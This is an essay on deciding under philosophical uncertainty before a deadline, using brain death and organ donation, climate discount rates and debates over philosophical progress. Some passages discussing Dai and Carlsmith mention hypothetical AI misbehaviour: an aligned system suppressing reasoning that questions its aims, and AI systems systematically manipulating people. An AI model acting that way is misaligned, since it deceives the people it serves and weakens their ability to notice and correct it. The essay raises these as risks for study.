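# Reaching justified confidence on philosophical questions before a decision is due

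## What philosophical competence means and why deadlines matter

Some practical decisions depend on unsettled philosophical questions. For example, a hospital patient's brain may have permanently stopped working while oxygen from a ventilator keeps the heart beating. Surgeons may take the organs for transplant if the patient is dead, but doing so is killing if the patient is still alive. The staff must act on one answer within days, while philosophers still disagree about what death is.

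How to decide well in such a position is a problem for epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief, and for metaphilosophy. Timothy Williamson (2025), in *Reflecting on One's Own Philosophical Practice*, defines metaphilosophy as philosophical reflection on philosophy itself, so the question of how philosophers ought to reason is also a philosophical one. In practice, metaphilosophy covers what philosophical reasoning is, when it works and how people could do it better.

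For the purpose of making decisions, a question is philosophical if there is no agreed method for finding or checking an answer. Doctors can run a trial to learn whether a drug lowers blood pressure, but no scan or trial would settle whether a body with a beating heart and a dead brain is a living person, because people who disagree about this can agree about everything a scan could show. A question can stop being philosophical, as questions about motion and matter did once physicists agreed on how to test the answers.

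A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.95 in each of twenty claims expects about one of them to be false. Confidence is justified when the credence is no higher than the evidence supports, including evidence about the person's own reliability. A deadline is the time when a decision is made or becomes irreversible, whether or not the question behind it is settled. Many deadlines are unwritten. For example, if hospital staff keep a ventilator running while they consider whether the patient is dead, they are treating the patient as alive in the meantime. Once the organs fail, the people waiting for them can no longer receive them.

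### Being right, reasoning well and knowing one's reliability

Suppose the patient is in fact dead, and three members of the hospital's ethics committee give their views. The nurse is 99% sure the patient is dead, because a lecturer told her in training that such patients are dead and she has never heard an objection. The surgeon has read both sides for years and can answer every objection he knows of. He is 90% sure the patient is alive, and nobody has yet thought of the argument that would have changed his mind. The chaplain is only 60% sure the patient is dead, because she has changed her mind about this twice in ten years and felt certain each time.

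The nurse has the right answer but little else. The surgeon is wrong, although he is the best reasoner in the room. The chaplain may be an ordinary reasoner, but only she takes account of how often she has been mistaken when she states her confidence. A committee that has to choose by Friday needs to know how often each person giving an opinion has been mistaken.

Her ability is also the hardest to acquire. A weather forecaster can check how often it rained on the days she gave a 70% chance of rain. Nobody can check past verdicts on the nature of death this way, because there is no agreed list of correct answers. A commenter on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), a forum post by Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money, thought the remedy was more contact with the world. The commenter argued that humans are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning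 without it, and that founding a company would clear up more philosophical confusion than thinking hard in isolation. When Dai asked which philosophical questions this would clarify, the commenter mentioned practical decision-making and learning one's own values. That is a fair account of what such experience teaches, but it does little to help the surgeon, because companies fail when founders misjudge people or money and hardly ever because a founder was wrong about what death is.

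Metaphilosophical competence is the ability to recognise good philosophical reasoning, improve it, and know how far to trust it. This requires more than a theory of method. Williamson discusses cases in which a philosopher's view of how philosophy works is in tension with how they practise it.

An early use of the term comes from *My take on agent foundations* (2018), a forum post about the research programme of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the mathematics of ideal reasoning and choice. The post interprets that programme as an attempt to specify metaphilosophical competence formally, which could include specifying what keeps a reasoner out of "epistemic pits", errors from which its own further thinking may never free it. The post's example is the logical induction criterion, a standard for reasoners that assign probabilities to mathematical statements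 before they can prove or refute them. The criterion treats the probabilities as market prices and requires that no trader of a certain kind can make unlimited profits by betting against them. This rules out permanent errors that such a trader could keep exploiting. However, the guarantee holds only in the limit, after unbounded time, so a reasoner can meet the criterion and still be badly wrong on any particular date.

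A reader of the post objected to its vocabulary, defining philosophical competence as being good at philosophy, and metaphilosophical competence as being good at working out how to do philosophy or how to teach a machine to do it. The post's author conceded using the term for a mixture of philosophical competence and general rationality, but defended this with a hunch that enough of any one of these abilities brings the others with it. The reader replied that someone could discover a procedure for doing philosophy but be unable to carry it out efficiently, or work out what rational action is without being moved to act on it.

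This reflected a disagreement about what philosophy is. The author took it to be a special case of science in which theories are hypotheses that try to fit intuitions, and the intuitions happen to be very sparse and noisy data. The reader thought philosophy was circular because it had no foundations that everyone accepts, so a critic could always challenge a theory's assumptions. The difference matters for justified confidence because a careful person can estimate the size of the error in noisy data, as statisticians do every day. But if the assumptions behind the estimate are in dispute, so is the estimate, and the chaplain's rough discount for past mistakes may be about as good as anyone can do.

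### Dai's account of philosophy as a slow method

Dai's *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) starts from the idea that philosophy is what people do with confusing questions, those for which they have no other established method. It is useful when people meet a case that their existing habits do not fit. Before ventilators, the heart, lungs and brain stopped within minutes of one another, so a doctor could confirm death by checking any one of them. Ventilators can keep the heart and lungs working after the brain has stopped. People facing such an unfamiliar case can notice that they are confused and begin to reason, whereas a simpler learner would keep applying its old rule.

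Dai goes further and suggests that philosophy may be a fully general way of solving problems, but offers little support beyond saying there seems to be no reason to think otherwise. On this account, the method trades speed for generality and is painfully slow. Humanity has worked on some philosophical problems for hundreds or thousands of years without reaching final solutions, and Dai sees little chance that one person working alone for a lifetime could reach justifiably high confidence on many of them. That would explain why people have mostly used philosophy to find faster methods for whole classes of problems. For example, they worked out how science should proceed and then left the scientific questions to scientists. Metaphilosophy would similarly use philosophy to find faster methods for solving philosophical problems.

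A mathematical proof may take decades to find, but once it is written out in full, others can check it step by step, and the argument normally ends after a round or two of corrections. Dai compares this to problems in the complexity class NP, whose solutions are quick to check even when they are slow to find. In philosophy, by contrast, a critic can question any step, a defender can question the criticism, and perhaps no fixed number of rounds is enough to settle every problem.

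Dai describes the resulting predicament using a machine devised by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape and usually delivers its answer by stopping. Schmidhuber's General Turing Machine can change what it has already written, and it need never stop. It counts as having solved a problem if its output settles on the correct answer after a finite number of changes.

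The halting problem is a small example. The task is to say whether a given computer program will ever finish running. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no ordinary machine can answer correctly for every program, but a machine that is allowed to revise its answer will eventually be right about each one. It first writes "never finishes", then runs the program and changes its answer to "finishes" if the program stops, so it revises at most once. Someone who reads "never finishes" after an hour still cannot tell whether the answer will change. There can be no general rule for how long to wait, because an ordinary machine could use that rule to solve the halting problem.

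Suppose the observer has to act by a deadline *D*, and the machine changes its answer for the last time at *T*. The answer on the tape at *D* is sure to be correct only if *T* ≤ *D*, and the observer can't learn *T* from the tape. So their credence in the current answer should roughly equal their credence that the last change has already happened, with some allowance for the chance that the current answer is correct but will be replaced for a while before it returns. The hospital committee is in this position. This week's best account of death may be the one philosophers will still hold in five hundred years, but nothing about the account would show that.

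If a philosophical answer has gone unrevised for a long time, that is some evidence that it won't change again, though weaker evidence than it looks. One of Dai's commenters gave the example of defining knowledge as justified true belief, which the commenter said stood as the solution for 2,300 years until Edmund Gettier found counterexamples. That figure is too high, since Plato raises a definition of this kind in the *Theaetetus* but has Socrates reject it in the same dialogue. Many philosophers did accept the definition in the middle of the twentieth century, however, and Gettier needed only three pages in 1963 to change that. The strength of the evidence depends on how quickly errors of that kind tend to surface and on whether anyone was looking for them. The observer of the halting machine at least knows that it is running, whereas a philosophical answer can go unrevised for a century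 because nobody was working on the question.

The comparison also assumes that philosophy makes progress toward answers. Thousands of years without final solutions are equally consistent with slow convergence and with no convergence. The commenter who recommended founding a company suspected that there might be no correct way to do philosophy, only what people make up from their prior beliefs and surroundings, and Dai accepted this as a definite possibility. If this is true of some question, more time will not help answer it, and a decision-maker who sees only the current state of the debate cannot easily tell whether the question needs more time or has no answer to find.

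Another commenter on the 2019 post rejected the whole picture, writing that philosophy is bad at answering questions but good at asking them and at separating out manageable parts of big questions for some science to work on. Most philosophers, the commenter added, misunderstand their job. Someone replied that the sciences split off from philosophy, so the answers of physics are in a sense philosophy's answers too, but that is largely a dispute over who gets the credit. A more substantive reply was that philosophers propose answers all the time but lack a way to eliminate the bad ones, so the number of credible candidates tends to grow.

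The slicing view is partly useful to someone with a deadline. A committee can separate what medicine can establish, such as which functions the patient has lost and whether they could return, from the question of whether losing them amounts to death. The committee will then know exactly what it is unsure about, but it will still have to decide that remaining question, which no science has a method for answering.

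### Bostrom's deadline and Dai's reply

The phrase "philosophy with a deadline" comes from the last chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about machines far more intelligent than humans. Katja Grace summarised the chapter for an online reading group in *Superintelligence 29* (2015). Bostrom treats a discovery as making information available earlier than it would otherwise have been, so its value is the difference made by having the information in the meantime. For many questions in mathematics and philosophy, that difference is small, and later people or machines will probably be better equipped to answer them. According to one participant in the group, Bostrom quotes a colleague's remark that a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, shows that the winner was capable of something important and did not do it. Bostrom concludes that people should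 work first on questions whose answers are needed soon, in which he includes the safety of AI.

The argument sorts questions by when someone needs the answer, regardless of how deep or old they are. Philosophers can leave the nature of numbers to the next century with little harm, but the hospital needs an answer to its question for every such patient. Much therefore depends on which philosophical questions can wait, and the reading group did not simply accept Bostrom's view on this. One member objected that the hardest problems in the book are philosophical, beginning with what anyone means by "value", and that it would be ideal to slow science down until philosophy caught up.

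Dai came to a similar worry in a different way. *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* describes how Dai's interests moved from science at the age of ten through the philosophy of science, probability theory and decision theory to metaphilosophy at about thirty-five, as Dai kept asking where each subject's foundations came from. Dai's posts on metaphilosophy go back to *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* in 2010. By 2019 Dai also had the practical concern that a civilisation with powerful AI could waste most of the future's potential by following wrong philosophical ideas.

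This challenges the step in Bostrom's argument that leaves the remaining questions to better-equipped successors. Dai describes an unnamed colleague who expects to do this by having the first safe AI system create software copies of human minds and leaving philosophy to the copies. The plan works only if the successors reason well about philosophy and nobody makes an irreversible mistake before they begin, and Dai doubts both conditions will hold. *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* (2025) raises the possibility that training an AI system to share human aims would also teach it to suppress philosophical reasoning that casts doubt on those aims, which would leave it in the nurse's position. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai uses the welfare of AI systems to illustrate the timing problem. Knowing how to treat these systems may require a good understanding of consciousness,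 and Dai thinks at least one such problem will probably stay unsolved unless AI development pauses for decades.

That is a forecast about how fast philosophy progresses, and we can't derive one from the revising machine. The machine shows why an observer may be unable to recognise a final answer, but not whether questions like these usually take ten years or a thousand to answer.

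## Finding the philosophical questions inside a decision

The philosophical questions in a decision are often hard to see. For example, when a government decides how much to spend on sea defences, the question of how much people in the next century should count may appear in the minister's spreadsheet as a percentage. It helps to find such questions early, because they take a long time to answer and many turn out not to need an answer by the deadline.

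### Listing the claims and replacing them

The people deciding should start by writing down every claim the decision relies on, including those they all accept. The hospital committee's list would include these claims: the patient's brain has stopped working, it will not recover, a person whose brain has permanently stopped is dead, surgeons must never kill a patient for organs, and the recipient will probably survive.

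They should then mark the philosophical claims, the ones that no measurement could settle. The committee would mark only the claims about death and killing, since doctors can check the other three.

Next the committee replaces each marked claim with its serious rivals and works out the best action again. A rival is serious if people who know the main objections to it still hold it. Suppose the committee adopts an account of death on which a body with a beating heart is alive. The rule against killing then forbids the operation. But that rule also has a rival, because the bioethicists Robert Truog and Franklin Miller argue that such patients are alive and that surgeons may still take their organs if the patients consented beforehand. On that view, the choice no longer depends on what death is. The committee therefore has to try combinations of rivals as well as each one alone.

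If the best action is the same whichever answer is correct, the committee can leave the question to philosophers. If the best action depends on the answer but can be reversed later, the committee can act on its best current view and set a date to review it. Questions that change an irreversible action deserve most of the remaining time. If one of these is still open when the decision is due, the committee will need a rule for acting under moral uncertainty, or uncertainty about which moral theory is correct.

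### The climate discount rate

In 2006 the economist Nicholas Stern published a review of climate change for the British government that called for large and early cuts in emissions. The economist William Nordhaus, who had built one of the best-known models of the climate and the economy, favoured a slower start. *Debating Climate Economics*, a report on Stern and his critics, quotes him attributing the Stern Review's conclusions to an "extreme assumption about discounting".

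Discounting converts future amounts of money into present ones. As the report explains, someone who borrows £100 at 3% interest owes £103 a year later, so at a 3% discount rate £103 next year has a present value of £100. Over *t* years, economists divide the future amount by (1 + *r*)^*t*, where *r* is the discount rate. Many of them choose *r* using a formula named after the philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey:

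*r* = δ + η*g*

The symbol δ (delta) stands for the rate of pure time preference, the discount people apply to wellbeing just because it comes later. If δ is 1.5% a year, wellbeing a century from now counts about 23% as much as the same wellbeing today. If δ is 0.1%, it counts about 90% as much.

The growth rate of consumption per person is *g*. At 1.3% a year, people in a century will be about 3.6 times as rich as people now, and at 2% they will be about 7.2 times as rich. η (eta) describes how quickly an extra dollar loses value as its owner gets richer. If η is 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, and if η is 2, a quarter as much. The product η*g* is therefore a discount applied because later people will probably need the money less.

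Stern used a δ of 0.1%, an η of 1 and a *g* of 1.3%, which gives a discount rate of 1.4%. Damage of $1 million in 100 years then counts as $1,000,000 ÷ 1.014^100, or about $249,000 today. Nordhaus used a δ of 1.5%, an η of 2 and a *g* of 2%, which gives a rate of 5.5%. The same damage then counts as about $4,700, less than a fiftieth of Stern's figure.

But holding the rate at 5.5% for a whole century exaggerates Nordhaus's position, because growth slows over time in his model. *A Question of Balance* (2008) gives an average rate of about 4% over the century. At that rate the damage counts as about $20,000, still less than a tenth of Stern's figure.

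Of the three inputs, only *g* is purely empirical, since it is a forecast that can be checked against later data. Stern's δ is partly ethical and partly empirical. He held that a person's date of birth should not affect how much their wellbeing counts, which alone would make δ zero, and he added 0.1% for the annual chance of human extinction. Economists can estimate η from how people handle risk or how governments tax the rich, but no measurement could show that this behaviour should determine what people owe their descendants.

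Beckerman and Hepburn (2007), in *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review*, criticise Stern's treatment of δ as unbalanced because it ignores agent-relative ethics. On such views, a person's obligations depend partly on who they are and how they are related to the people affected, so parents may put their own children before strangers. They trace this approach to David Hume and think it probably matches public attitudes across the world. Its popularity does not make it correct, but its history makes it a serious rival to Stern's position, and it supports giving less weight to later generations. It does not obviously support a constant yearly rate, because someone may care much more about their children than about their great-grandchildren but hardly distinguish between the ninth generation and the tenth.

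Nordhaus instead chose δ and η together so that the formula would match the returns investors actually earn. In *A Discounting Rule for the Social Cost of Carbon*, Newell, Pizer and Prest note that economists still disagree about both parameters, and they similarly fit them to evidence on interest rates and uncertain growth. This gives a government a number it can use, but that markets should set the number is still a philosophical claim to mark.

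A good argument supports that claim. If $100,000 earns 5.5% a year for a century, it grows to about $21 million, which would compensate later people many times over for $1 million of damage. Even someone with a δ of zero should prefer the investment if it will earn that return and someone will pay the proceeds to those later people. Both conditions are empirical, and the second is doubtful, since no government can bind its successors for a hundred years.

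Suppose a government can prevent the $1 million of damage by paying $100,000 today for a sea wall that has no other benefits. The table replaces Stern's values with Nordhaus's one at a time, and then does the reverse.

| Values used | δ | η | *g* | *r* | Present value of the damage | Build the wall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $249,000 | Yes |
| Stern with Nordhaus's *g* | 0.1% | 1 | 2% | 2.1% | $125,000 | Yes |
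| Stern with Nordhaus's η | 0.1% | 2 | 1.3% | 2.7% | $70,000 | No |
| Stern with Nordhaus's δ | 1.5% | 1 | 1.3% | 2.8% | $63,000 | No |
| Nordhaus with Stern's η | 1.5% | 1 | 2% | 3.5% | $32,000 | No |
| Nordhaus with Stern's δ | 0.1% | 2 | 2% | 4.1% | $18,000 | No |
| Nordhaus with Stern's *g* | 1.5% | 2 | 1.3% | 4.1% | $18,000 | No |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | $4,700 | No |

Starting from Stern's values, the disagreement about growth doesn't affect the choice, but changing either δ or η reverses it. Starting from Nordhaus's values, no single change justifies the wall. An official who tested only single changes from Nordhaus's values would wrongly conclude that neither ethical question mattered, because changing δ and η together raises the present value to $125,000, which justifies the wall.

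The price also matters. At $3,000, the wall would be worth building in every row of the table, and at $300,000 it would be worth building in none. At $100,000, with Stern's other two values, it is worth building if δ is below about 1.03%, so officials can decide whether δ is below that figure without needing its exact value.

Whether they can revisit the answer depends on the decision. If the damage is a century away, they can put off building the wall, reconsider δ in ten years and still have time to build it. But much of the carbon dioxide from a power station stays in the air for centuries, so a government that uses the same δ to approve the station may be unable to reverse the effects.

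### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

The discount rate is visible in the calculation, but the people deciding leave other philosophical claims off the list because they don't know they are relying on them. Dai gives examples from the design of AI systems in a forum post, *Please, Don’t Roll Your Own Metaethics* (2025), and in replies to its readers. Metaethics is the study of what values and morality are, rather than which actions are right.

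Moral realism holds that there are moral truths independent of anyone's attitudes, and anti-realism denies this. Dai argues that if realism is true, building an AI system to follow human values would be pointless, because the system ought to find the moral truth and follow that. If realism is false, a system designed to find the moral truth would be disastrous, because it would be searching for something that does not exist and would have the power to act on whatever it came up with.

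Dai's other example is noncognitivism, the anti-realist view that moral statements express attitudes and are neither true nor false. Dai takes it to imply that people cannot be wrong about their values, so a designer who accepts it has no reason to build a system that helps people think about them. If people can be wrong, a system without that help would leave their moral errors in place. Dai suspects that many researchers who hold no theory of metaethics also assume people cannot be wrong about their values, by never asking how people should reason about them.

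These inferences from theory to design are open to question. A realist may think that human moral judgements are the best evidence of moral truth, and so see good reason to build a system around them. Some noncognitivists, notably Simon Blackburn, argue that people can be mistaken about their values in the sense that they would give them up after improving their outlook. One of Dai's readers pointed out that academic theories of metaethics often leave open how to find out what the right values are. So the claim that a particular theory requires a particular design also belongs on the list, and it has rivals of its own. Dai's examples still show that a design can depend on a position its makers never considered.

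Another reader proposed avoiding philosophy and relying on the science of how human morality evolved. The reader then named the metaethical theory behind the proposal, naturalism, which treats moral facts as part of the natural world. Evolutionary psychology may explain why people value what they do, but building a system around that explanation relies on a claim that the science cannot test.

Dai advises looking for designs that do not depend on a contested position. For each plausible view that people now hold, the designers should explain why their scheme would lead to a good or at least acceptable outcome if that view were true. If they can't, they should tell the executives or officials in charge, who will then know what the scheme assumes before deciding whether to approve it. Dai does not object to people inventing new theories of metaethics, only to their staking something highly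 consequential on them, and compares such theories to untested codes in cryptography.

Transplant medicine has an example of such a design. A healthy adult can donate a kidney and live with the other one, so the surgeon does not need to decide what counts as death. But nobody can donate their heart and survive, and a hospital that accepted only living donors would let some patients die. There may be no scheme that is acceptable on every view, or it may achieve much less than one that relies on a particular view. Dai's check also covers only the positions people hold now, and the correct one may be one that nobody has thought of.

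### Which errors are permanent

Checking a scheme against every position takes too much work for a design team to do it for every concept it uses. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at the AI company Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, gives reasons to think the team often doesn't need to. He agrees that a good future probably requires people to get many philosophical questions right eventually, but he thinks that for now they need to take the next few steps well and don't have to solve those questions or even know how they will solve them.

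He argues in part that people get philosophical questions wrong all the time and carry on anyway. His examples include whether a hot dog is a sandwich, whether a remark was dishonest, and whether a fetus is a person. He accepts that such mistakes can do great harm, but thinks they threaten humanity's future only if they put it permanently on the wrong path. He also notes that nobody needs subtle philosophy to see that an AI system should not kill everyone or lie about its motives.

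He adds that borderline cases often matter less than clear ones. Someone who values life may wonder whether a self-replicating pattern in a computer simulation is alive. There may be no answer, and if the pattern is alive, the features that make it a borderline case may also give it less of what the person values in living things. Precision matters more when a system tries to maximise something, because maximising tends to push it towards strange cases. A system that only stays within the bounds of honesty is less likely to reach them than one that tries to be as honest as possible.

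The argument about borderline cases works when a case is borderline because it lacks something important. It fails when a case seems borderline only because people lack information. An octopus may suffer as badly as a dog even if nobody knows whether it can suffer. The argument also fails when something else depends on the classification. The people waiting for the organs have a great deal at stake, even if the hospital's patient has little left to lose.

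"Life goes on" is also a lower standard than most decision-makers can accept. Carlsmith is asking which errors would ruin humanity's future. If the hospital took organs from a living patient, it would kill the patient without ruining humanity's future. The people deciding should therefore say whose losses they are counting before they call an error survivable.

To test whether an error is permanent, they can suppose that someone will show in thirty years that their answer was wrong. The error is permanent if people then could not recognise the correction, could not act on it, or could not repair the damage. A decision not to build a sea wall can easily be corrected if the damage is still seventy years away. An error by the hospital would be permanent whichever option it chose, because the committee can neither revive a patient whom the surgeons killed nor recover organs that it allowed to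 fail. Since waiting is no safer, the committee has to compare the two losses.

Carlsmith's main example of a permanent error is AI systems drawing the line between legitimate persuasion and manipulation in the wrong place. If they did this and manipulated people systematically, those people might never see what had gone wrong. He thinks philosophers understand this line poorly, and expects very capable AI systems to face unfamiliar cases of it constantly. Such a system may be unable to ask people where the line is, because the case is too complex or there is no time. It may also foresee that the answer will depend on how it presents the question, so asking could itself be manipulation.

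In other cases people might recognise the mistake but be unable to act on it. Carlsmith mentions early decisions about settling space and about world government after the arrival of advanced AI. These could lead to lock-in, where people can no longer in practice revise a choice or a set of values. He also includes wrong answers that merely go uncorrected for too long, which matters for decisions that seem easy to revisit. A government can change its discount rate in any year, but a wrong δ causes no visible failure that would prompt a change. Someone therefore has to be responsible for raising the question again.

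## How often and how fast philosophical questions have been settled

A committee whose decision depends on a philosophical question has to judge whether anyone will settle the question before the deadline. It can start from a base rate, the share of similar questions that were settled within a similar time. That share depends on the measure of progress, and philosophers use several.

The most demanding measure of progress is agreement on a true answer. Philosophers also make progress by refuting a position without agreeing on a replacement, as happened with Gettier's counterexamples. They can also work out which answers are possible and what accepting each one would commit them to, or hand a question over to a science. In 1688 William Molyneux asked the philosopher John Locke whether a person born blind who gained sight could tell a cube from a sphere just by looking. In 2011 scientists published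 tests on five young people in India who had recently gained sight through surgery. At first the patients could not match the shapes they saw to shapes they had felt.

A committee gets its answer only if philosophers converge or a science takes over the whole question. Refutations only rule out some of its options, and with better understanding the committee can see what each remaining option would commit it to.

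### Less agreement than in the sciences

The best-known argument that philosophical questions are rarely settled is David Chalmers's *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2015). He thinks philosophy obviously makes some progress and asks why it doesn't make more. He measures progress by convergence and compares philosophy with mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. The comparison covers only the big questions, meaning those that people in a field would list as its biggest. In philosophy, these include how the mind is related to the body, whether there is a god, whether people have free will and what the basic principles of morality are.

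Convergence over a period is the rise in agreement between its start and its end. One measure of agreement that he suggests is Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ

Here *D*ₒ is the amount of disagreement observed between pairs of people, and *D*ₑ is the amount that chance alone would produce. If everyone agrees, α is 1, and if they agree no more than chance would predict, it is 0. He would adjust the scale so that a rise from 79% to 99% agreement counts for more than a rise from 40% to 60%. He then calls convergence "large" if it matches what the hard sciences achieved on their own big questions in the same period. The argument runs:

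1. Philosophers have not converged to a large degree on the big questions.
2. If they have not converged to a large degree, they have not converged to a large degree on the truth.
3. So they have not converged to a large degree on the truth.

The second premise could be false, even though it looks like a truism, because science sets the standard for "large". If scientists had mostly converged on falsehoods while philosophers moved slightly towards the truth, philosophers could have converged less overall but more on true answers. Chalmers finds this implausible because scientists can choose correctly among a few broad options even when their theories turn out to be wrong in detail, as many do. For example, nineteenth-century chemists were right that atoms exist, although they were wrong about what atoms are like.

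Most of the argument therefore rests on the first premise. The ideal evidence would be surveys of every field in 1809, 1909 and 2009, but nobody carried out the earlier ones. He relies on a survey of philosophers from 2009 and on two old lists of problems. In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert published 23 problems for the new century. Mathematicians have clearly solved around ten of them and partly solved another seven. In 1912 Bertrand Russell published *The Problems of Philosophy*. Philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of the problems in it, and have come close on almost none.

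The two lists are not quite comparable, because Hilbert and Russell chose their questions differently, and this probably explains some of the gap. Hilbert was convinced that every mathematical problem could be solved and wanted to direct research, whereas Russell was introducing general readers to questions already famous for being hard to solve.

Chalmers argues that crediting philosophy with the answers of physics would not close the gap, because the comparison can start in 1809 or 1909, after physics had separated from philosophy. Psychology, economics and linguistics split off later, but they resolved only a small fraction of the big questions of the time. He accepts that there has been major movement towards atheism and minor movement on several other questions. On an optimistic reading, he says, perhaps 10–20% more philosophers in 2009 than in 1809 had true beliefs about the big questions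 of 1809, a gain of at most about 1% per decade.

### Why arguments don't end the disagreement

Mathematicians and experimenters start from axioms and observations that nearly everyone in their field accepts. Philosophers can rarely reach a big conclusion from premises like that, because their arguments usually include at least one premise that an opponent can reject without giving up much.

Suppose the surgeon's critics on the hospital committee argue that anyone who has permanently lost the capacity for consciousness is dead, and that the patient has lost it. The surgeon can deny the first premise by pointing to patients who will never be conscious again but who breathe without a machine, and whom few people would bury. His critics can answer that those patients are dead too. Philosophers call this biting the bullet, which means accepting a very counterintuitive consequence of a theory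 to keep the theory. Both sides now know more about their own views, but neither has to concede.

In this way, arguments eliminate crude versions of a view and leave refined ones. They work better against a view than for one, since one good counterexample can refute a definition. When Chalmers asked philosophers online for arguments that nearly all their colleagues accept, the great majority of the suggestions were against some fairly specific position.

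Another obstacle, according to *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026), is that philosophers are very reluctant to rely on other experts' findings. They have divided their work into small questions as scientists do, which would make sense if others could take the results for granted and combine them to answer bigger questions. Philosophers' output has grown over the long term without bringing convergence, so a committee shouldn't assume that more papers on its question will bring an answer closer.

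Chalmers considers seven deeper explanations for the lack of convergence and thinks each may be partly right, though even together they don't fully explain it. The last column of the table adds what each explanation would imply about whether time will help.

| Explanation | Difficulty | Would waiting help? |
|---|---|---|
| Questions leave philosophy once someone finds a method for answering them | It doesn't explain why the remaining questions still lack a method | Yes, if someone is close to finding one |
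| There is no objective truth to converge on | This is plausible for parts of ethics but not for philosophy as a whole | No |
| The two sides use the same words in different senses | A real disagreement often remains once they clarify the words | Hardly, since people can clarify words quickly |
| The questions are remote from clear data | So are many questions in theoretical science and mathematics | Only if new data could bear on the question |
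| Philosophers' training, careers and loyalties get in the way | Scientists have these too | Only if the profession changes |
| Human minds are badly suited to these questions | Nobody has said exactly what the flaw is | Only with better methods or better reasoners |
| Evolution did not favour philosophical ability | It probably did not favour abstract mathematics either | Only with better methods or better reasoners |

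A committee can test one of these explanations in an afternoon by having each member write down what they mean by "dead". If a nurse means that the patient will never wake and a surgeon means that the body no longer works as a whole, they may agree about the patient's condition and disagree only about the word. They would still have to decide which condition makes it permissible to take the organs.

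### Old problems and their successors

Daniel Stoljar, in *Philosophical Progress* (2017), thinks philosophers have done much better than this. He argues that a name such as "the mind-body problem" has referred to different problems at different times, and that philosophers have solved many of the earlier ones. Because the newer problems have the same names, it looks as if nothing has changed. For example, René Descartes argued in 1637 that no machine could reply sensibly to whatever people said to it, and he took this as a sign that human beings are more than machines. Computer programs now routinely give sensible replies, and most people who discuss the mind-body problem are asking about conscious experience instead.

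The question of when a person is dead has a similar history. In the early nineteenth century, doctors found it hard to tell a corpse from someone in a deep faint, and many people feared being buried alive. In the 1840s the French doctor Eugène Bouchut won a prize for work proposing that doctors listen for a heartbeat with a stethoscope. The hospital committee is asking a different question in the same words. Its members can hear the heart beating, and they want to know whether that makes the patient alive.

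So even if Stoljar is right, his view is of little help to someone who needs an answer to the successor question. The stethoscope did not help anyone decide about a patient on a ventilator. His view does suggest that the committee's question is newer than its name implies, and a question left open for sixty years is weaker evidence of intractability than one left open since Plato.

The historical evidence for Stoljar's optimism is also in dispute. *Is There Progress in Philosophy?* replies to his claim that there is progress on "all or reasonably many of the big questions". It objects that he avoids the historical record, and that some controversies about the mind are essentially unchanged since the seventeenth century. If so, a committee can't assume that philosophers who use an old name for a problem are always discussing a new one.

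Eric Dietrich goes much further in *There Is No Progress in Philosophy* (2011). He imagines Aristotle visiting a modern university, where a physics lecture would bewilder him but he could soon join in a philosophy class. The example is good evidence that philosophy's topics have lasted, but it doesn't show that philosophy has made no progress. Aristotle would have to learn a lot of logic, and he would meet objections that nobody had thought of in his lifetime.

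Much of this dispute is about what to count. Shan (2022), in *The unexamined philosophy is not worth doing*, concludes that philosophers don't need a concept of progress and would do better to give an account of philosophical success. Dellsen, Lawler and Norton, in *How Would Disagreement Undermine Progress*, distinguish making progress from being able to tell that someone has made it. Some philosophers could have found the right account of death while most still reject it, but this would be of little use to a hospital that can't tell which account is right.

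### Answers that depend on assumptions

In *Unsolvable Problems and Philosophical Progress*, Rapaport (1982) argues that philosophical problems have solutions, but that every solution depends on assumptions. Someone who defends a solution *S* has established only that *S* follows from some set of principles *A*. Sceptics conclude that a problem is unsolvable when every proposed solution rests on principles that somebody rejects. Rapaport replies that general acceptance is neither necessary nor sufficient for an answer to be correct. Physicists accepted Newton's theory although it was not strictly true, and geologists long rejected Alfred Wegener's correct claim that continents move.

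He thinks mathematics works the same way, except that mathematicians agree on nearly all their assumptions. In 1878 Georg Cantor proposed the continuum hypothesis, which says that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. By 1963, 85 years later, Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen had shown between them that the standard axioms of set theory can neither prove nor refute it. This settled what follows from those axioms about the hypothesis, but not whether the hypothesis is true. In a 2020 survey, 38% of the philosophers who answered thought there was a definite fact about whether it is true, 29% thought there wasn't, and the rest gave other answers.

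On this view, learning what won't work is progress, because people also learn which principles they would have to accept to make it work. Philosophers can often give such a conditional answer before a deadline. They can tell the committee that if a person is a living organism, and a body that maintains its own circulation with a ventilator's help is a living organism, then the patient is alive. The committee must still decide whether to accept both conditions.

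Rapaport thinks people should eventually commit to some set of principles. If the reasons on each side are equal, he sees nothing irrational in choosing by coin toss. That may be acceptable for choosing a theory to work on, but it is poor advice for a hospital choosing between two accounts of death, because the reasons for each can be equally strong while a mistake on one side does far more harm than a mistake on the other.

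### What philosophers answered in 2009 and 2020

The best evidence of where philosophers stand comes from surveys by PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical writing. Its main 2009 survey went to about 2,000 members of 99 leading departments, mostly in English-speaking countries, and 931 of them (about 47%) completed it. The survey had 30 questions, each with two to four possible answers. Respondents could accept an answer, lean towards it or give another reply, such as that the question was unclear. On 23 of the questions, the most popular answer had less than 60% support.

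The 2020 survey went to 7,685 philosophers in more countries, and 1,785 (23%) completed it. It repeated the 30 questions from 2009 and added 70 more. To measure change, the organisers compared the 2009 answers with those of 648 philosophers at 100 similar departments, where the response rate was 27%.

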